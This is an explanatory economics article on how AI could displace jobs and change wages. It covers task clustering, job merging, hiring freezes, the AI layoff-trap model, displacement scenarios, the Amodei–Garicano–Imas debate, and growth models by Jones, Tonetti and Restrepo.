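Edhan and Hellman's benchmark assumes that the tasks AI can do are scattered randomly across jobs, which is unlikely to be accurate because AI is much better at some kinds of task than at others. Suppose half of all jobs are desk jobs and half are physical, each with 20 core tasks. AI does 99 percent of the desk tasks and none of the physical ones, which is 49.5 percent of all tasks. If those tasks were scattered randomly across all jobs, AI would fully automate fewer than one job in a million. Because they are concentrated in desk jobs, it fully automates 82 percent of desk jobs, or 41 percent of all jobs.

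Clustering can also protect jobs from full automation. Suppose every job has 19 tasks that AI can do and one that it can't, such as answering for the result in court. AI then does 95 percent of all tasks but fully automates no job. If the tasks it can't do were scattered at random across jobs, it would fully automate 36 percent of them.

The total amount of work that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to how many whole jobs it can do, which also depends on whether the tasks it can't do are spread across all jobs or concentrated in a few. Exposure scores suggest that they are concentrated, since language models can help with much office work but little of the work on building sites. Garicano's argument about accountability suggests that these tasks are more evenly spread, at least among senior office jobs.

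### Losing jobs while the human tasks remain

#### Weak demand in many occupations at once

By the headcount formula, an occupation in which AI does half the work for free keeps 71 of every 100 workers if the elasticity of demand is 0.5. If this happens to paralegals, the other 29 can look for work as claims handlers or office managers, unless the same thing happens to those occupations in the same few years.

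In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from an institute at Anthropic, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model displacement in the US economy up to 2030 under three scenarios. They assume that AI affects workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and no others. They also assume that when a task gets 1 percent cheaper, firms buy only about 0.5 percent more of it. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them.

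| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks for every four that AI automates | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

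In the extreme scenario, AI does about half of the work in cognitive occupations, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model doesn't group tasks into jobs, so it can't show how many jobs AI would fully automate. But if AI did a random half of all cognitive tasks and each cognitive job had five core tasks, it would fully automate only about 3 percent of those jobs. Most of the losses in this scenario could therefore come from jobs that still include work for people.

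#### Merging what is left of several jobs

Suppose a small insurance office employs a claims handler, a bookkeeper and a receptionist, and AI does 32 of each person's 40 hours of weekly work. The handler still inspects damaged houses, the bookkeeper still rings suppliers about odd invoices, and the receptionist still deals with upset visitors. These tasks take 24 hours a week in total, so one person could do all of them. Two of the three people are then out of work, even though AI has not fully automated any of the jobs.

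In an office this small, the need for a whole person in each role had protected all three jobs. A large insurer could cut 100 claims handlers to 20 without changing the role, but an office with one handler can save labour only by merging jobs or cutting hours.

In a medical example from Gans, a hospital has radiologists who read scans and advise other doctors, and separate technical staff who check quality and oversee the software. Once AI reads the scans, the hospital could combine advising and oversight in one clinical role or keep two specialists. Gans points out that a skill that set the old wage may no longer be needed after such a change, while one that hardly mattered becomes central. The merged job may therefore go to someone who held neither of the old ones.

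Jobs can't always be merged. One person can't inspect a house and receive visitors at the same time, some tasks need different licences, and an insurer may not want the same person to approve and pay a claim. Where such conflicts are common, more of the original jobs will survive.

#### Not replacing people who leave

Korinek and colleagues estimate that, in normal times, about 0.63 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs and become unemployed each month. If employers stopped hiring in cognitive occupations, employment there would fall by 7 percent in a year and by 23 percent in three and a half years. The 23 percent fall is slightly larger than the one in the extreme scenario, and it requires no layoffs.

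A real hiring freeze would reduce employment more slowly, because people hold on to their jobs when other jobs are scarce. In US data from 2001 to 2019, the rate at which people quit fell by about 0.5 percent when the chance of finding a job fell by 1 percent. If that chance halved, about a third fewer people would quit, and employment would fall by about 17 percent over the same period. This calculation leaves out retirements, which would speed up the decline.

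Recent graduates should be among the first to feel such a freeze. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. The rate among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without a degree. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate also showed no significant rise in 2026.

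This makes it unlikely that a general hiring freeze has happened so far. But it is consistent with the payroll evidence that young people are losing ground in exposed occupations, since some of them may have found other kinds of work.

### What happens when displaced workers spend less

Workers are also customers, so layoffs at one company reduce sales at others. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why companies would keep cutting jobs if they could all foresee this. They mention Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

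In the model, several identical firms sell to the same customers, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. For example, seven firms might pay people $100 a task, while an AI does a task for $30. Fitting the AI into the firm's work costs nothing for the easiest task, and the cost rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each automated task therefore saves the firm $70 before the fitting cost and removes $35 of spending on the firms' products (half of the $70 in pay that the worker doesn't recover).

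The $35 loss is spread over all seven firms, so the firm that automates the task loses only $5. That firm keeps automating until the fitting cost reaches $65, at 65 percent of its tasks. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35 percent.

| Per firm, for every 100 tasks | Each firm decides alone | The firms decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 65 | 35 |
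| Gain in profit, compared with no automation | $163 | $613 |
| Workers' income (originally $10,000) | $5,450 | $7,550 |

Workers and owners are both worse off when the firms decide separately. But a firm that stopped at 35 tasks while its rivals went on to 65 would lose a further $450, so none of them holds back. In general, if ℓ is the spending lost per automated task, *N* the number of firms and *k* the fitting cost of the hardest task, competition raises the automated share by

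ℓ × (1 − 1/*N*) ÷ *k*

The formula gives 30 percentage points here. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and so automate the right amount. The excess grows with the number of competitors.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, $30 in this example, would fully correct the problem. A universal basic income would support people's spending, but it wouldn't change what a firm gains by automating one more task. Retraining would help by raising the share of lost pay that workers recover. If displaced workers recovered all of it, the problem would disappear, and if they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little.

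The model shows how competition can push firms into large job cuts even when automation is far from complete. It doesn't produce a downward spiral, because each firm's output is fixed and lower spending reduces prices instead of causing more layoffs. The model also covers a single industry in a single period, and in the basic version the owners spend none of their profits in that industry.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding more industries would make things worse, because layoffs in each would reduce sales in all of them. But owners who spend or invest their extra profits elsewhere would also create work there, and the model can't be used to determine which effect is larger. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a structural weakness, not a crisis already under way. Korinek and colleagues leave out the feedback from layoffs to sales, so if it proved strong, unemployment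 in their scenarios would be higher.

### What absorbs displaced workers, and how fast

New tasks are one source of work. According to Korinek and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks in the US roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987 but appeared at only about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The modest scenario assumes that the recent rate continues, and the extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people.

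People can also move into other occupations. In the extreme scenario, electricians, care workers and others outside the cognitive group earn about a third more in 2030 than they would have without AI, because the economy is much larger and their work is scarce. Cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less than they would have. This gap gives people a strong reason to switch, and in the model's long run everyone who wants work finds it at a single wage, which AI typically raises.

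Moving to a new kind of occupation takes time. In past US data, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside the cognitive occupations. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. The model probably overstates the appeal of switching because it assumes that people who switch immediately earn the new occupation's full wage. Displaced workers have usually taken pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, and those who changed occupation took the largest cuts. The model also assumes that robots take over no physical work before 2030.

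The speed of displacement affects unemployment even if every displaced worker eventually finds a job. Suppose AI displaces 10 million workers in a workforce of 100 million, and each needs eight months to find a new job. Eight months is what the median respondent expected when Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults.

| Time over which the losses happen | Jobs lost per year | Extra people unemployed at any time | Added to the unemployment rate |
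|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million | 0.7 million | 0.7 points |
| 2 years | 5 million | 3.3 million | 3.3 points |

The real difference would be larger, because a job search takes longer when many people are looking for the same work. AT&T took about sixty years to replace its operators, and most operators left within ten years anyway. If an AI system reached every office in two years, ordinary turnover would account for far less of the adjustment.

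### Where Amodei, Garicano and Imas disagree

In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could wipe out half of entry-level office jobs, as Morris (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs*. He expected this within one to five years, with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*). He described a possible future in which the economy grows by 10 percent a year while 20 percent of people have no job. That is close to the extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 percent and unemployment 12 percent.

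Amodei's remark in May 2026 about the last tenth of a job sounded more hopeful, but he qualified it at the same briefing, saying that AI is "moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining a system this way could cause big disruption, according to Lichtenberg. Two weeks later he warned of a "serious employment crisis" in a Fox News interview, according to ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of “serious employment crisis”* (2026).

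The two positions are compatible if, as with his farmers, the last tenth grows only until machines take that over too.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, presents this as contradicting Amodei's forecast, but McCrory was describing the present. In a paper with Korinek and others, McCrory also wrote that the small effects so far fit either a modest change or the very beginning of an extreme one.

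#### Amodei and Garicano

In Silicon Continent, Garicano replied to the Fox News interview. He argues that the forecast confuses automating tasks with ending jobs, and he expects no mass unemployment in rich countries that can pay for the transition. But he accepts that AI is disrupting junior careers and that labour's share of income may fall.

Amodei and Garicano differ over whether jobs keep a task that only people can do. Amodei expects AI developers to close the remaining gaps one after another. Garicano thinks that many gaps do not depend on how capable AI is, because organisations need someone who can settle conflicts and take the blame.

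Garicano's reply is stronger for senior jobs than for the entry-level jobs in the forecast, because a junior analyst seldom settles conflicts or answers for the result. Firms could also cut half of their entry-level jobs without eliminating any occupation, by hiring one analyst where they used to hire two. To rule that out, Garicano would have to show that demand for junior work will grow, not only that some of it will remain.

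#### Amodei and Imas

Imas largely accepts Amodei's view of the technology. In *What will be scarce?*, he supposes that machines can make nearly everything people make now, and asks where the money would go. He expects it to go to what he calls the *relational sector*. He told Dwarkesh in an interview that this covers goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. His examples include nursing, teaching, therapy, live performance and restaurants. He puts US employment in such work at nearly 50 million.

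Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things that machines could make and $20,000 on services from people. If AI halves the price of the things machines could make and the household buys the same amount, the household saves $20,000. If it spends three-quarters of the savings on services from people, its spending on them rises from $20,000 to $35,000.

Imas has several kinds of evidence that spending would move this way:

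- Agriculture employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. One study he cites attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices.
- The richest fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.
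- In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44 percent and of AI-made prints by 21 percent.
- Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided that this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

In a comment on the essay, Philip Trammell objected that comparing rich and poor households at one time doesn't show what everyone will buy once AI has made them richer and invented many new products. He argues that people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and that in every period the rich have spent more than the poor on work done by people. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, because inventors kept producing new things to buy. Imas, however, makes a narrower claim than the one Trammell attacks. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and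 argues only that it will stay substantial.

Amodei and Imas differ mainly on whether demand for human work will grow fast enough. The shift out of farming took most of a century, while Amodei's forecast covers five years. Demand also depends on who has the money. If the household in the example lost a $20,000 part-time office job, the lower prices would only make up for the lost pay, leaving nothing extra to spend on services. Imas says his argument works best in rich countries, where rising incomes can pay for the transition.

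#### Garicano and Imas

Garicano and Imas both expect people to go on working, but for different reasons. Imas thinks human tasks will survive because customers prefer a person, even when a machine could do the work equally well, while Garicano thinks they will survive mostly because organisations need people with authority. Garicano accepts that spending will shift as Imas describes, but asks what would become of the office workers, engineers and middle managers who are neither craftspeople nor carers. He believes organisations will need more human work than customers will ask for.

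Garicano's and Imas's predictions would diverge if governments let AI systems hold authority and legal responsibility. AI could then replace many of the managers Garicano describes, while demand for the nurses and teachers Imas describes would stay the same. If people instead came to like AI teachers and therapists as much as human ones, the jobs Imas describes would be the ones at risk. In May 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a small piece of evidence for Imas's view. According to Fortune (2026), he had tried letting AI answer his messages but went back to answering them himself because he found that people care about dealing with each other.

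## What happens if no essential task needs a person?

If Amodei is right that AI's remaining gaps will close, AI and robots could eventually do everything that production requires. By the core-task calculation, most jobs could keep some human work until machines did nearly all tasks, so the last few tasks would matter a great deal. Economists have studied how much those tasks are worth to the whole economy.

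### What unlimited software would be worth

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply the idea behind Kremer's O-ring model to total output, and call essential tasks *weak links*. How much a weak link holds back output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of one task is unlimited.

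The arithmetic is simplest when σ is one half. Divide the economy into software, *S*, and everything else, *E*. Total output *Y* then follows

1/*Y* = *a*/*S* + *b*/*E*

where *a* and *b* are constants. In competitive markets, each term's share of the total equals that part's share of income. If software earns a share *s* of all income, *a*/*S* equals *s*/*Y*. Unlimited software makes that term zero and leaves (1 − *s*)/*Y*, so output rises by a factor of

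1/(1 − *s*)

Software is about 2 percent of US output, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Similarly, if 2 minutes of a 100-minute journey are on a motorway, an infinitely fast car on that stretch would save 2 minutes.

For other values of σ, the factor is 1/(1 − *s*) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ).

| Work that becomes unlimited | Share of income | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
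|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 times the output | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, mainly because studies of how firms substitute between capital and labour find low values. They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers, which has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously. This fall is expected if σ is below 1, because the price of computing then falls faster than its use grows.

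The calculation holds everything else fixed, so the people who used to write software produce nothing elsewhere. If they moved to other work and were equally productive there, output at a σ of one half would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*)², a gain of 4 percent for software and 125 percent for all cognitive work. This shift is the focus effect for a whole economy. It more than doubles the gain, but the gain is still finite.

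### How fast the weak links disappear

In the full model, machines take over more tasks over time, the extra output funds research, and the research improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti use US history to set the speed of this process. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of private-business tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, the US would have lost at least 87 percent of its later productivity growth, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did.

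The estimates depend on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed the tasks and judged when machines took them over. If automation actually went half as fast as the tool judged, the machines' minimum lead would be 0.1 points a year instead of 3.6.

| | AI continues past patterns | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
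| Growth at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | Infinite, if machines can do every essential task |

The infinite income means only that the model's growth rate rises without limit. In newer runs that Jones presented in May (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), growth reaches 13 percent in the fast case.

The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, machine output eventually becomes so plentiful that nearly all income goes to people, and growth slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines can do everything, people's share of income falls to zero and growth explodes. In a middle case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and people keep a little over 60 percent of income. In the slower scenario,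 growth is almost identical in all three cases for the next 75 years, so growth figures from that period could not be used to predict the long-run outcome.

#### The reply that bottlenecks will fall sooner

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor thinks this is much too slow, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list work that may need people for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and AI to outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. After that, limits such as energy would still slow growth, but a shortage of human work would not. The blogger notes that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, before much of AI's recent progress.

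Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives an economic reason why bottlenecks might be automated faster. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion. In practice, companies would earn most by automating whatever was holding back output, so they would aim their research there. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. When tasks are complements, the economy shifts towards the tasks that people do, for which AI has little data. Doing these tasks produces the data that later lets AI take them over, so wages may rise at first but stagnate in the long run. Amodei similarly argues that developers can train each model on whatever the last one did badly.

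These replies give good reasons to expect faster progress than the historical average, at least in cognitive work. The blogger's forecast also requires equally fast progress in physical work, but the main evidence is AI's record on cognitive benchmarks. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 race for robot cars.

### Why pay can rise and then fall

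An invented economy of 100 workers, each producing $100 of output a day, shows how the last tasks affect pay. The economy then gets machines that can do the work of 900 more people, at any task engineers have adapted them to. All tasks matter equally, and σ is one half.

| Share of tasks that machines do | Output per worker | Daily pay | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $100 | 100% |
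| 50% | $360 | $324 | 90% |
| 75% | $800 | $400 | 50% |
| 85% | $973 | $213 | 22% |
| 90% | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |

When machines do half of the tasks, workers move to the other half and do twice as much of each. Those tasks are still scarcer than the machines' tasks, so an extra worker adds a lot. Pay peaks at about $433 when machines do 68 percent of the tasks. After that, workers are concentrated on so few tasks that those tasks become less scarce, and an extra worker adds less. At 90 percent, workers do as much of each of their tasks as machines do of each of theirs, and a worker is worth exactly as much as a machine that does the same work.

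With more machines, pay peaks higher and then falls more steeply. If the machines could do the work of 9,900 people, pay would peak at $3,025 a day when they did 90 percent of the tasks and fall back to $100 when they did 99 percent.

Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, finds the same pattern in a computer simulation. Pay rises with automation until the displacement effect outweighs the productivity effect, then falls, while people's share of income falls throughout. The baseline σ is 2, meaning tasks replace one another easily, so the pattern doesn't require weak links.

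In Tritsaris's basic model, pay ends at zero because the calculation raises the automated share to 100 percent. Firms in the example above would stop at 90 percent, since beyond that point a worker costs less than the machine. Tritsaris also ran a fuller model 500 times with different assumptions. People's share of income tended to be lower where automation was higher, but pay had no clear relationship with automation. Pay could therefore rise and then fall, but it follows different paths under other assumptions.

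Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that people's share of income is above the level at which pay peaks in the United States and 11 other industrialised countries, which suggests that further automation would still raise wages there. They attribute 16 percent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the decline in that share. Their result is about average pay, so people in particular occupations could still suffer large losses. They also find that the share at which pay peaks depends on the amount of capital per worker, which AI investment is changing.

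### Pay when computing can do everything

In the last row of the table, people and machines are interchangeable, and total output is $100 for each worker plus $100 for each machine that does a worker's job. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that a class of economies ends up in a similar position under two assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, by which he means that people know how to do every kind of work, including physical work through robots, with a finite amount of computing. The second is that the supply of computing grows without limit.

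Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in his own way, to mean work that the economy needs more of to keep growing. Producing energy and delivering goods are possible examples, and they remain bottlenecks after machines take them over. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing without more of it, as may be true of live performance, hospitality or academic economics.

Machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing to do it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because so many people already do it that the pay is too low to justify using computing instead.

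If people compete with AI in all the work they do, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *c* × *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of computing, *H* is the number of people, *c* is the computing needed to replace one person, and *A* is the value of a unit of computing. A worker earns *A* × *c*, the value of the computing that the worker saves. Restrepo lets *c* differ between skills. People in purely human supplementary work earn less than the computing that could replace them would cost.

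In the example, *A* × *c* is $100. If the machines grow from the equivalent of 900 workers to 9,900 and engineers adapt them to every task, total output rises from $100,000 to $1 million a day. Each person's pay stays at $100 a day, and people's share of income falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

That share tends to zero as computing grows. By the estimates Restrepo cites, a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. All human brains together would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. But that limit is very far off, since he puts today's computers at 10²¹ operations a second, enough to match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains.

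#### Are workers better off than before?

Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before any automation. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. They would earn what they used to. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently.

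Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a response to the paper, that this compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers are starting from partial automation. In the example, the final pay of $100 is no worse than pay at the beginning, but it is a quarter of the $400 that workers earned when machines did 75 percent of the tasks.

The proof also assumes that people and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo accepts this, but says that AI should also help to expand their supply, and that the sum of wages and income from land would still rise. A rise in that sum would do little for a worker who rents. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses a similar point Jones has made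 about growth, and notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

#### Other objections

Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, so twice as many people and twice as much computing produce twice as much output. Thompson and colleagues doubt this partly because people change what they buy as they get richer and may eventually have enough of some things. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) raises a different problem. With constant returns, people can keep their jobs even if AI is more productive at every task, because firms use AI where its advantage is greatest. But if AI systems work in large teams, scale effects can lower their costs even when they get no better at individual tasks, and people can then lose those jobs.

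Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing can replace every kind of work. For example, people watch sport partly because the athletes are human. The researchers don't think this undermines the main result, because growth could continue as long as AI could do enough of the other work.

They object that Restrepo takes growth in the supply of computing as given, although yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They cite an earlier study, which Thompson co-wrote, estimating that people would remain cheaper for some visual tasks for decades even if AI's costs halved every year. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. The slowdown in processors could therefore delay Restrepo's outcome without preventing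 it.

How the economy reaches that point also affects workers' pay. If computing is the constraint, firms automate a skill's last task only when the computing has become as cheap as the worker, so pay changes gradually. If knowing how to automate the task is the constraint, computing may already be cheap when the method is found. Someone who earned $400 a day because no machine could do the work might then earn $100 as soon as one could. Restrepo expects a real transition to mix gradual and sudden changes, and warns that the sudden ones could sharply increase inequality.

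### What if computing becomes plentiful and useful work does not?

In Restrepo's model, computing never becomes worthless because the economy can always use more of it. Garicano considers what happens if the economy can't. His model has a supply of *problems*, meaning work that someone would pay to have done, and a supply of computing that can attempt them. The outcome depends on which is scarcer and on whether AI can work without a person.

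Suppose a solved problem is worth $1 and AI solves 80 percent of those it attempts, so computing earns 80 cents per problem attempted. A worker can solve 60 percent alone and asks the AI about the other 40 percent. Each question takes the AI a fifth of the time a whole problem would. Together they also solve 80 percent, but they use only 8 percent as much computing, since a fifth of 40 percent is 8 percent. The worker saves the other 92 percent and is therefore worth 92 percent of what computing earns per problem, or about 74 cents.

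| | What computing earns per problem | What the right to work on a problem costs | Worker's pay per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing is scarce | 80 cents | 0 | 74 cents |
| Computing is plentiful, and AI can work alone | 0 | 80 cents | 0 |
| Computing is plentiful, but every problem needs a person | 0 | 0 | 80 cents |

The worker earns money by saving computing when computing is scarce. If every problem needs a person, human time is scarce instead, so the worker gets the AI's help for free and keeps the full 80 cents.

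People are left without work only in the second case, where some computing is idle and saving it is worth nothing. Whoever controls the problems can have AI solve 80 percent of them for free, and has no reason to pay a person who can't solve any of the rest. Only people who know more than the AI keep their jobs, and their number shrinks as the AI improves.

Restrepo's economy avoids this case because it assumes constant returns, so the objections to that assumption matter here too. If land, materials or customers' wants eventually limited output, extra computing would add less and less to it. The price of computing would then fall, along with any wages that depended on it.

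Garicano's solution is for firms to keep packaging new problems for AI, at a cost. Competition drives the price of a problem down to that cost, and computing earns the rest of the 80 cents. If new problems cost 30 cents each to create, firms keep creating them until computing is scarce again. Computing then earns 50 cents a problem and the worker earns 46 cents. If new problems cost more than 80 cents each, firms create none and the worker earns nothing. People are left without work only if AI can work alone, computing outgrows the supply of problems, and new problems are expensive to create.

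Creating new problems keeps pay above zero, but not necessarily high enough to live on. When the cost is 75 cents, computing earns 5 cents a problem and the worker earns less than that.
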